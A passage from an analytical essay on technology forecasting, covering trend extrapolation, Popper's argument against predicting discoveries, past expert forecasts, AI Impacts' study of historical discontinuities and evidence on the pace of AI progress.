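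The smooth curve also relates cost to the number of trials rather than to years. If inventors make the same number of trials every year and $\gamma d$ is 3, the cost falls by 21% between year 10 and year 20, but the next 21% fall takes until year 40. Search therefore leads to Moore's law only if the number of trials grows exponentially, just as Wright's law does only if production grows exponentially.

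### One method after another

Both mechanisms so far involve improving an existing technology. The performance of most methods follows an S-curve, starting slowly, growing rapidly and then levelling off as the method reaches its limit. Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that exponential growth continues because a new method takes over when the old one is exhausted. He also argued that progress leads to more progress, because people use each generation of technology to create the next and success attracts more resources.

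Kurzweil's main example is computing. He plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 could buy for 49 machines across the twentieth century. The machines used five successive technologies: mechanical devices, electrical relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law in its original sense, about transistors on a chip, covers only the last of these. The combined curve steepened, from doubling every three years before 1950 to doubling every year by 2001. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and some other method to continue the trend.

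A joined curve is a steady exponential only if new methods arrive on schedule and raise the ceiling by enough. If a new method arrives every ten years and levels off at 30 times the last one's ceiling, performance grows by about 41% a year over the long run. If one method arrives five years late, average growth over those fifteen years drops to 25% a year.

Critics questioned whether the joined curve can predict anything. Jaron Lanier's *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000) suggested that such trends may come from connecting arbitrarily chosen milestones. A LessWrong essay, *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, also suspects cherry-picking, because many technologies have not followed the law and Kurzweil does not mention them. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to the assumption that a successor technology will appear. He noted that the chip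 industry was worried about whether nanotechnology could extend Moore's law, while believers in the singularity took for granted that it could.

Kurzweil gave part of an answer in his *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. He agreed that nobody should extend a line through historical milestones when the time axis is logarithmic, and said that his milestone charts show only that change has accelerated. Forecasters may extend a measured quantity, such as computing power per dollar, plotted against ordinary time. Even then, they must check that methods that can continue the trend are available and will not level off too soon.

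This reply answers the charge that milestones are arbitrary fairly well for computing, because calculations per dollar are measurable and no one has to decide what counts as a milestone. But it doesn't justify choosing computing as the example. People draw joined curves for technologies whose successors arrived, so these curves are weak evidence of how often successors arrive. Even on this reply, the curve is not enough, because a forecaster must also check that a successor is available. That check requires the kind of judgement about particular technologies that extrapolation was supposed to make unnecessary.

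The essay *Technology Forecasting* points out that a trend can outlast any one method, because any alternative that works can continue it. Critics who prove that a method will soon reach its limit therefore haven't proved that the trend will end. If five alternatives each have an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. The chance is lower if the alternatives share an obstacle, such as the same physical limit.

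### What made AI training more efficient

AI researchers can test these ideas better than researchers in most fields because they can rebuild old methods and compare them with new ones. A standard measure of progress is the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, this amounts to a gain of about 22,000 times. They estimated that the transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 that most language models now use, contributed a factor of about 7, or a fifth of the total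 on a logarithmic scale. On these figures, most of the progress came from other sources.

However, the smoothness of this trend was partly an assumption. Ho and colleagues modelled progress as a constant exponential, but versions in which larger models benefited more from new methods fitted almost as well. They also warned that they had not directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain. When they allowed the rate to change once, progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017 than before, though they did not consider this strong evidence of a speed-up. Compute and methods improved together, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that this makes it hard to say which caused a given improvement.

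In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed or replaced individual features of a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most features each saved less than half the compute, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching to the transformer, gives a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, the main earlier design, but the measured improvement was only 7.9-fold.

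They then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this widening gap to the compute levels of 2023 and broke down the total gain as follows, with shares calculated on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

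| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better division of compute between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The second row refers to "Chinchilla" scaling, a 2022 rule for increasing training data in step with model size. The first two changes account for 88% of the total. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that progress had come more in bursts than smooth trends suggest.

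The total is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues, and some of the gap may come from many small improvements the experiments left out. But even if all of it did, the transformer would still account for 59% of the gain. The extrapolation is a more serious weakness, because the largest transformer had about 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), tiny by the standards of 2023. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho finds the case for scale-dependent gains persuasive but not conclusive, as it involves extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also say the results are sensitive to how the LSTM scales, which few researchers have studied.

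If they are right, the smooth curve has another source besides averaging, search and succession. Compute budgets for notable models grew by about 4.1 times a year. If one invention's advantage grows with compute and compute grows steadily, the measured gain in efficiency also grows steadily, even if nobody invents anything else. The size of that gain depends heavily on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever-larger modern transformers that use only part of the network for each piece of text. The efficiency of this series improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

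### Later evidence on data

Neither study separated better methods from better training data very well. Ho suspects that most of the gain he and his colleagues attributed to algorithms came from data. Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations. At their largest compute budget, data improvements contributed a factor of 12.0 and model improvements a factor of 3.7.

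This result doesn't contradict the estimate for the transformer, because the 2019 recipe, GPT-2, already used one. It covers the period after the transformer was introduced, when the gains from model design were modest, as Gundlach and colleagues also found. The data gains came largely from collecting more text and filtering it better, which is closer to Hanson's many small insights than to a single stroke of genius. They weren't perfectly regular, though. The Pile, a later collection, did worse on this test than the 2019 one, but its more varied contents may not have counted in its favor there.

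Patel and Han trained only small models, which may benefit more from carefully chosen data than large ones do. They also think many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made training possible at large scale, a benefit their comparison could not measure.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past algorithmic progress mostly benefited large models, but offers another possible reason, which is that researchers expected compute to keep growing and so developed methods suited to large scale. If compute had stayed fixed, they might have found more methods that work well at small scale. In that case, the experiments are right about where the gains came from but overstate how much progress would slow if compute stopped growing.

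### What this means for each side

The AI case shows that a smooth record is weak evidence of many small inventions, because one invention and a steady rise in spending may also produce it. Forecasters of training efficiency should therefore state what they assume about compute. If they assume that compute will stop growing, they can't simply extend a trend from years in which it grew fourfold annually.

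The transformer is a good example for people who stress genius, because Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this one idea mattered more than all the others combined. It also seems to have brought an immediate jump. They put its advantage at about 77 times at 2017 compute levels, and earlier research put it at 20 to 50 times. At one halving every eight months, even a factor of 20 equals nearly three years of progress. But much of the eventual gain came later, as developers spent more on compute, and a forecaster could have extrapolated that part in 2018 without having foreseen the idea. The size of the gain doesn't show whether the idea needed the particular people who had it.

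## What a curve leaves out: which invention comes next and what it will do

A forecaster who gets the rate of progress right still doesn't know which invention will come next or how people will use it. Some philosophers argue that no amount of data could reveal the next invention, because nobody can fully describe a discovery before making it.

### Popper's argument

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked "historicism", his name for the belief that history follows laws from which people can work out its coming stages. As Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts, he thought the arguments he had developed by 1935 showed only that historicism was a poor method. He later added what he considered a logical refutation:

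1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper's reason for the second step is that nobody can know today what people will first learn tomorrow. If a scientist or a calculating machine could work out next year's results now, those results would already be known. He concluded that there can be no theoretical science of history comparable to theoretical physics.

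Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with an imagined Stone Age conversation. One speaker predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, then realizes that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it by describing it.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch distinguished predictions, which follow from a good explanation of how something works, from prophecies, which are claims to know what nobody can know yet. He thinks even probabilities can be prophecies. Someone playing Russian roulette knows the possible outcomes and their chances. But the future of a civilization depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, so nobody can list the possible outcomes or assign them probabilities.

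### What the argument rules out

Popper's argument is about the content of a discovery. Someone starting a crossword may be able to predict that she will finish within an hour without knowing any of the answers. Farmer and Lafond's solar forecast likewise gave a price but no cell design. Popper accepted a limit of this kind. In a remark that Naimisha Forest quotes, he said the argument does not refute every kind of social prediction. He also allowed that economists could predict what would happen under stated conditions.

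Deutsch's version is a more direct threat to forecasts of rates. If breakthroughs in a field arrive at random about once every thirty years, the chance of at least one in the next $t$ years is

$$1-e^{-t/30},$$

or 28% for ten years. The formula requires no description of the breakthrough, but it does assume that the rate will stay the same. A future discovery, such as a better way of doing research, could change it. By Deutsch's standard, the forecast is a prophecy unless somebody can explain why the rate should hold.

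Logic alone can't settle whether a trend will hold, but hindcasts provide some evidence. Farmer and Lafond's errors grew with the forecast horizon in nearly the way their formula predicts, which we would not expect if unforeseen ideas made all odds meaningless. This is a reason to trust rough odds on the cost of technologies already in production. It gives little reason to trust odds about a civilization, or about a named invention that has never happened and so has no past rate.

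The strength of Popper's conclusion also depends on how much new knowledge affects the thing being forecast. The number of 70-year-olds in 2050 depends only slightly on new ideas, because those people are already alive. The price of computing depends heavily on new ideas, but on a great many of them. Popper's argument is strongest against forecasts of events like wars, where the outcome might depend on a single idea.

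An article in Mises Wire, an online economics magazine, questions whether Popper's conclusion follows. It objects that he hasn't shown by logic that unforeseen knowledge will arrive, and that predictions based on a law of history could hold even if his argument is right. The first objection is correct but doesn't help forecasters much, since people will almost certainly keep learning things. The second would help them only if they had such a law.

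Popper also argued against treating trends as laws. A law holds wherever its conditions are met, but a trend belongs to one period of history and lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. His example, which the decision-making blog Farnam Street quotes, is that someone who watches a single caterpillar, however carefully, can't predict that it will become a butterfly.

This is a better objection to extrapolation than the logical refutation because it applies to rates as well as to the content of discoveries. There is only one world economy to observe, and Hanson had only three or four past changes in its growth rate from which to guess the next. Forecasters of technology costs are better off because they can compare dozens of technologies. But most of those technologies developed in the same century under similar economic conditions, so a change in those conditions could disrupt many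 of the trends at once.

MacIntyre's example also allows more forecasting than it seems to. His speaker invents the wheel because he describes how to build one. He could instead have predicted a device that would let one person move a load that then needed ten, without saying how it would work. Predictions of when an invention will arrive usually take this form. People can forecast "fusion power by 2050" without knowing how to build the reactor, so Popper's argument doesn't rule out such forecasts.

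A description of what an invention would do is no evidence that anyone can make it. Rule Forty Two's *Welcome to the Future* reproduces a list by the writer Arthur C. Clarke of inventions that people had imagined in advance. The list includes submarines and telephones, but also invisibility, levitation and communication with the dead. Clarke contrasted these with discoveries that nobody had imagined, such as X-rays. Forecasters who name future inventions can therefore include some that never arrive and miss things that no one has imagined yet.

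### Forecasts that named inventions

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made one of the best-known attempts to name future inventions. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Eighty-two experts took part in six panels, and each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart.

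Gordon and Helmer asked the science panel to list breakthroughs that were both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years, so the panel could only name inventions that somebody already wanted and could describe. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that their study could not be expected to uncover unexpected breakthroughs. Other forecasters of the time conceded the same, and Time's *The Futurists* gives the splitting of the atom as an example of what they thought unpredictable.

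The panel's suggestions produced a list of 49 items, of which 31 reached the final chart. The table shows the dates by which the panel thought some of them had an even chance of happening.

| Breakthrough | Median date | Middle half of estimates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, effective contraception | 1970 | 1970–1983 | Widely available |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No power station yet |
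| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not achieved |
| General immunization against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not achieved |
| Correction of some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | Possible for a few diseases |

The panel's forecast for gene therapy was impressive. It came only eleven years after the discovery of the structure of DNA, and the first clear successes followed around 2000. But Gordon and Helmer's combined picture of the future also included a permanent base on the Moon by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000.

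Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, reviewed the study for RAND. She counted artificial organs and automatic translation among its successes, but did not calculate an overall score. She noted that the experts had expected a world population of 8 billion in 2100, but it had already reached 7.8 billion by the time she wrote. The population panel had deliberately forecast less growth than past trends implied. Growth did slow, but much less than the panel expected.

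The experts disagreed more about distant events. For an event whose median date was $x$ years away, the middle half of the estimates ran on average from $\tfrac{2}{3}x$ to $\tfrac{5}{3}x$ years. Experts typically placed the date by which they were 90% confident 1.8 times as far away as the date at which they gave even odds. For fusion power, which the panel put 22 years away, this ratio gives 90% confidence by about 2004. Fusion power had not arrived by then, so even wide ranges were too narrow for some items.

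When Gordon and Helmer repeated questions, the experts' answers converged, and the range containing the middle half shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. But closer agreement doesn't mean the forecasts were more accurate. The median date for widespread use of personality-changing drugs moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983 within a few months. Gordon and Helmer had also reworded that question, so part of the change may have come from the experts understanding it differently.

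Three years later, in *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organization, published a longer list, of 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of technologists score the list. According to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), eight judges independently rated each forecast from 1 (remarkable and correct) to 5 (absurd), with 2 for a good forecast that had come true and 3 for something that had not happened yet. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

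About 45 of the 100 passed. The rule was slightly strict, because a forecast failed if seven judges gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3. Other forecasts, such as one about new techniques for keeping fit, were hard to judge because their wording was vague. Muehlhauser also points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same list, so we can't easily tell how difficult the successful forecasts were.

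The overconfidence is clearer. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. They probably did expect a success rate that high, because the book has a second list of "less likely" innovations, to which they gave odds equivalent to probabilities between 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser reasons that if everything on the main list was more likely than that, they must have given each item a chance above 83%.

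Albright reports that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, against 50% or less in each of the other eight fields, including materials, defense, aerospace and biotechnology. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and cheap, high-capacity communication. These predicted that existing kinds of technology would become cheap and common, which is close to forecasting a price. Human hibernation, among the worst-rated forecasts, required a discovery that nobody had made.

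Albright advises forecasters to look for sustained trends in underlying technologies, where falling costs make more complex applications possible and let more people contribute. On this view, trend extrapolation can help identify future inventions if cheaper components are the main thing missing. But it is easier to pick the right trend in hindsight. Gordon Moore had published his observation about transistors only two years before Kahn and Wiener's book. The economist John Kay argues that anyone who projected the rates of change of 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport, drugs and daily life, and underestimated it only in electronics.

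Even a correct forecast that electronics would become cheap did not identify their main uses. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) finds that early forecasts failed to predict the markets for the personal computer, the cell phone and the Internet. Forecasters had not imagined how falling prices would combine with network effects, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as others join.

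People sometimes misjudge an invention even after it exists. *Lack of imagination can stifle progress*, an article on the work of the economist Nathan Rosenberg, describes how Western Union turned down the chance to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent for $100,000. Western Union only had to predict what people would do with the telephone. That was difficult partly because many uses of an invention are further inventions, so Popper's argument applies to them too.

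### From a height on the curve to an ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise a related problem for AI in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that a line that has been straight for many years often stays straight for another year or two, but they say nobody knows what AI will be able to do when the line reaches a given height.

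Their example is perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th word that actually appears in a text of $N$ words, then

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right).$$

A language model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can tell in advance how well a model with a given perplexity will play chess, and that people have to run the AI to find out.

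A forecaster could predict a language model's perplexity almost perfectly and still miss a large improvement at chess. If one word in 10,000 is a chess move, and the model's probability for the correct move rises from 5% to 50%, perplexity falls by only about 0.02%.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that better algorithms can make such graphs irrelevant. This is a particular problem for graphs of the computing power used in training. If the power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, an ability that needs $10^{27}$ operations today will need an eighth of that in two years. Forecasters can extrapolate this efficiency trend too, so their dates become less certain but not meaningless.

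A better reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is to choose a measure closer to the ability in question. Chess players have ratings, and under the Elo system a player with a rating lead of $d$ points has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

In chess, a 200-point rating lead gives an expected score of 76%. The world champion is rated too, so forecasters could estimate when programs would beat the champion by extending the trend in the programs' ratings. They knew in advance what a given rating meant for a program's chances against the champion. But ratings could not show whether a program that beat the champion would be able to do anything else, and the first ones could only play chess.

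To cover a wider range of work, researchers can time skilled people on a set of tasks and find the task length at which an AI system succeeds on 50% of attempts. If this length reaches eight hours, the system can do about half of the tasks of the kinds tested that take skilled people a working day. This measure is a much better guide to practical abilities than perplexity, and a forecaster can extend its trend in the same way.

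The same success rate can have very different consequences. A system with a 50% chance of success on each task will complete a project of five tasks in a row about 3% of the time if any failure ruins the project. If someone needs only one of the tasks done and can easily check the result, five independent attempts will produce at least one success about 97% of the time. To predict what the system will do in practice, a forecaster also needs to know how people can check its work, what each attempt costs and how much harm a failure causes.

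Small gains in reliability can also produce large jumps in ability. In a job of 50 steps where any mistake ruins the whole job, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 0.5% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 61%. A forecaster who knows how the job divides into steps can predict this jump from the trend in reliability, but one who tracks only completed jobs will have almost no warning.

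Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore too pessimistic about predicting abilities that researchers have tested directly for years. Their pessimism is better justified for the threshold that concerns them most, the point at which an AI could kill everyone, because nobody can test that directly. Researchers can test abilities that might contribute to it, such as breaking into computers or planning over long periods, and extend those trends. But they would still have to judge which combination of abilities would be enough, and an AI might use an ability nobody had thought to test.

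## How often breakthroughs have broken a trend

Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts tested how well a forecasting rule works on average. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI may develop, instead looked for inventions that had broken a trend. They published their results in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which they last updated substantially in 2020.

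### Turning a jump into years

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped. They asked on social media, searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes, and offered rewards of $50 to $500 for strong examples, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. They then looked for measures with enough historical data, such as the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that they avoided measures nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, because these could jump for uninteresting reasons.

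To measure a discontinuity, they divided the new gain by the past gain per year, $g$, and subtracted the number of years since the last data point, $\Delta t$:

$$D=\frac{y_{\text{new}}-y_{\text{last}}}{g}-\Delta t.$$

In their example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress, but five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For exponential trends, $y$ is the logarithm of the measure. If a field makes no progress for a century and then returns to its old trend line in one jump, the formula gives a discontinuity of zero years.

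AI Impacts recorded every discontinuity equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and called those of at least a hundred years "large". Many discontinuities were unsurprising because the earlier data were sparse or erratic. A researcher therefore judged, without a statistical test, whether each new point clearly departed from a well-established trend, and called the discontinuity "robust" if it did. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) expected many small errors in the data, but said she would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three events from the list of large robust discontinuities.

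### Ten events in 38 trends

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust discontinuity. Ten events produced all of them.

| Event | Year | Measure | Discontinuity in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* (steamship) | 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
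| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
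| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. Among trends that had at least one, the average was 38%. The average trend had about one such jump per thousand years.

AI Impacts treats these rates as a loose upper bound because the researchers picked trends they thought likely to contain jumps. A forecaster who applied the 32% rate to an ordinary technology would probably expect far too many jumps. A smaller bias makes the rates too low, because the researchers followed some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it.

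The sample is also lopsided. Four of the ten events concern speed across the Atlantic. Sixteen of the trends measure a single feature of a product, such as a building's height or a ship's size, and they contain 32 of the 39 large discontinuities, robust or not. Six other trends, such as the amount of cotton ginned in a day, come closer to measuring what a product is for, and none of them had a large discontinuity.

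A technology can improve suddenly on one measure because its builders sacrifice the others. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, sent shells about 25 miles up, while the previous known record was about one mile. But it was inaccurate, carried a small payload and kept wearing out its barrel. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time, but nobody had thought it worth building. If so, the jump in altitude didn't require a breakthrough. It is harder to make a product much cheaper or more useful overall this way, which may be one reason Farmer and Lafond found few extreme surprises in costs.

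### Breakthroughs with and without a jump

Some of the jumps do fit the critics' view. Until 1858 the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took more than a week. The first transatlantic cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. It failed after about a month, and the second cable didn't follow until 1866.

Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, are an even better example. The highest known temperature for superconductivity rose slowly from 4.2 kelvin in 1911. Physicists developed a theory in 1957 that they understood to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. A ceramic reached roughly that limit in 1986, and the next year a related material, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, passed 90 kelvin. Neither the trend nor the best available theory would have predicted this jump.

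Other famous advances produced no such jump. The neural network AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs, and persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks. AI Impacts put it only a few years ahead of the previous trend. However, the contest had run only twice before, and the winning error rate had fallen from 28.2% to 25.8% between those two years. At 2.4 percentage points a year, a ten-year discontinuity would have required an error rate below zero. AI Impacts also tried other scales, on which a large enough jump was possible, but two earlier results can hardly establish a trend.

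The chess result is more convincing because the record is much longer. The rating of the best chess program never jumped more than ten years ahead of its trend between 1984 and 2018. Grace singles out 2008 as a noticeable departure from an otherwise smooth record, because the best program was four years ahead of the trend that year.

Penicillin did not cause a jump in the trend of US deaths from syphilis either. Deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could have been using it widely. An earlier drug seems to have worked almost as well in patients who took it, but was far more unpleasant. Penicillin's main advantage was therefore that it was less unpleasant, which a count of deaths only partly reflects. This result doesn't rule out jumps in the treatment of the other infections penicillin was used for.

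### How the measure and the curve change the answer

The telegraph jump exists only for short messages. At the speed of the first cable, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. AI Impacts used a message of 140 characters and found a jump of two thousand years. When it instead multiplied the amount of information a technology could carry by the distance, it found no jump of even ten years across all telecommunications from 1840 to 2015.

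The choice of curve matters just as much. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) covers the Royal Navy's largest class of warship from 1637 to 1876. Against the usual linear or exponential trends, the ships' tonnage had eleven discontinuities of between ten and a hundred years, and their displacement had six. But the ships had been growing at an accelerating rate that a hyperbola describes well:

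$$y=\frac{a}{t_0-t}.$$

Neither trend has a discontinuity of more than ten years when measured against a suitable hyperbola. The *Great Eastern* was a civilian ship, but if ships in general followed the same curve, its discontinuity would shrink from about 400 years to 11 or 13 years.

The hyperbola still isn't the right curve to forecast with, because it reaches infinity at $t_0$, which for these ships was in the late 1860s. By many measures, nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. A forecaster who used the hyperbola would have found the *Great Eastern* fairly unsurprising but been badly wrong about the ships that followed.

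Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, had the same problem with the time it takes to travel around the world. In *Discontinuous Progress*, he gives two estimates of how far the 1931 switch from ships and trains to a plane was off the trend: 11 years and 40.5 years. The first cosmonaut's flight is only a year off the trend in one of his models, but that model eventually predicts negative travel times. With straight-line extrapolation, the same record has about four discontinuities.

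### Jumps that another trend could have predicted

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, broke the trend in crossing speed because planes had been getting faster for sixteen years before they could fly that far. Grace notes that the Wright Flyer of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909. If the Flyer had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend. But a plane needed a range of about 1,600 miles before its speed counted toward the Atlantic record. When planes finally had that range, the first crossing averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

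Ballistic missiles are a more extreme case, because they fly unpowered for most of the way and so need great speed to go far. Even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, which was hundreds of years ahead of the trend in the late 1950s. Grace argues that someone watching the rocket trend could have predicted the jump, because rockets were improving faster than planes and were bound to beat the record by a wide margin once they were fast enough to cross the ocean.

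These cases weaken the critics' argument, because the forecaster's mistake would have been to extrapolate the record for all methods instead of each method's record separately. Looking at methods separately works only if the new method already has a record. Before 1986, for example, there was no series of gradually improving ceramics like YBa₂Cu₃O₇ to extrapolate.

### When the slope changed too

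Hanson thought economic history showed sharp changes in the slope of trends but hardly any in their level. AI Impacts found both kinds of change in technology, and they often happened at about the same time.

| Trend | Development | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest superconducting temperature | YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year |
| Airspeed record | Fairey Delta 2 (jet aircraft) | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
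| Land speed record | First jet-propelled vehicles | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |
| Brightest artificial light | Argon flashes, then lasers | About 0.5% a year | 90% a year |
| Books produced in Western Europe | Printing press | Doubling in 104 years | Doubling in 43 years |

For superconductors, the new rate was about fourteen times the old one, so within ten years the faster rate had added about as much progress as the original jump. No land speed record represented a jump of more than ten years' progress when measured against a single straight-line trend, even though progress became about ninety times faster. The jet-powered records came so close together that none was far above the average rate since the first record.

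Grace counted 15 trends with a relatively sharp change in growth rate. In 14 of them, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She suggested that a discontinuity may therefore be a warning of faster progress to come, but called this a quick observation that needed checking.

Some of the connection comes from the method. After a single discontinuity, AI Impacts kept using the old growth rate, and it generally recognized a new trend only after two discontinuities in a row. It can therefore count one or two discontinuities when a trend suddenly becomes steeper, even if there was no jump. Progress also sometimes stops after a jump. Five pyramids raised the height record from 13 meters to 146.5 meters in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

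### Technologies nobody picked for their jumps

Sempere tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He read a little about each and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He thought 12 of the 50 had a big one, including aviation, printing, radar and transistors. If a closer look confirmed a third of those 12 as large and robust, they would make up 8% of the 50 technologies, a quarter of the figure AI Impacts found.

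He also estimated that a technology that does jump has about a 1% chance of doing so each year. Multiplying this by a rounded share of 10% gives about 0.1% a year for technologies in general. AI Impacts' average is also 0.1%, but the match is weak evidence. Sempere guessed the one-third share, and based the 1% on an average wait of 88 years among technologies that had already jumped. If he had included technologies that had not yet jumped, his estimate would have been lower.

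Critics objected to what he counted as a big jump. One of his examples was petroleum, and a critic argued that use of a technology always soars when it replaces something worse. A better test is whether people's ability to heat their homes or travel long distances also jumped. This objection is a good reason to think his figure is too high.

Others worried that categories as broad as robotics contain so many technologies that one of them is likely to have jumped. Sempere found big jumps in 24% of the broad categories and 24% of the narrow ones, although medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad ones. The sample of 50 technologies is too small to settle whether broad categories make jumps look more common.

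A critic made the more basic objection that the whole distinction is almost useless, because with enough hindsight and enough variables to choose from, someone can always find a measure that rose smoothly. The critic suggested asking instead whether the effects were abrupt for other people who had to respond to them. Ships improved gradually in Europe, for example, but their effects were abrupt for the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he hadn't gone looking for smooth measures, and had counted wartime radar as a discontinuity even though it went through several versions. His reply defends his own count, but the critic is right that a smooth trend does not mean people will have time to prepare.

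### Whether AI progress sped up in 2024

AlexNet and chess were the only AI trends in AI Impacts' collection. Later AI systems are hard to classify for the same reason as the telegraph. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest language model a few months earlier, but its accuracy at predicting text stayed close to the existing trend.

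Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It analyzed record scores from December 2021 to December 2025 and found that two straight lines with a break in April 2024 fitted better than one. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 afterward. Epoch AI calls this a 90% acceleration, though the slopes give 85%. Because the fit used only 17 record-setting models, the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the break could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024.

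That analysis didn't test whether progress had been accelerating smoothly all along. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve, including a straight line and a hyperbola. The researchers fitted each curve to the early part of a record and scored it mainly on how well it predicted the next six months. This is a better test than the one for ship sizes, because fitting the past doesn't improve a curve's score.

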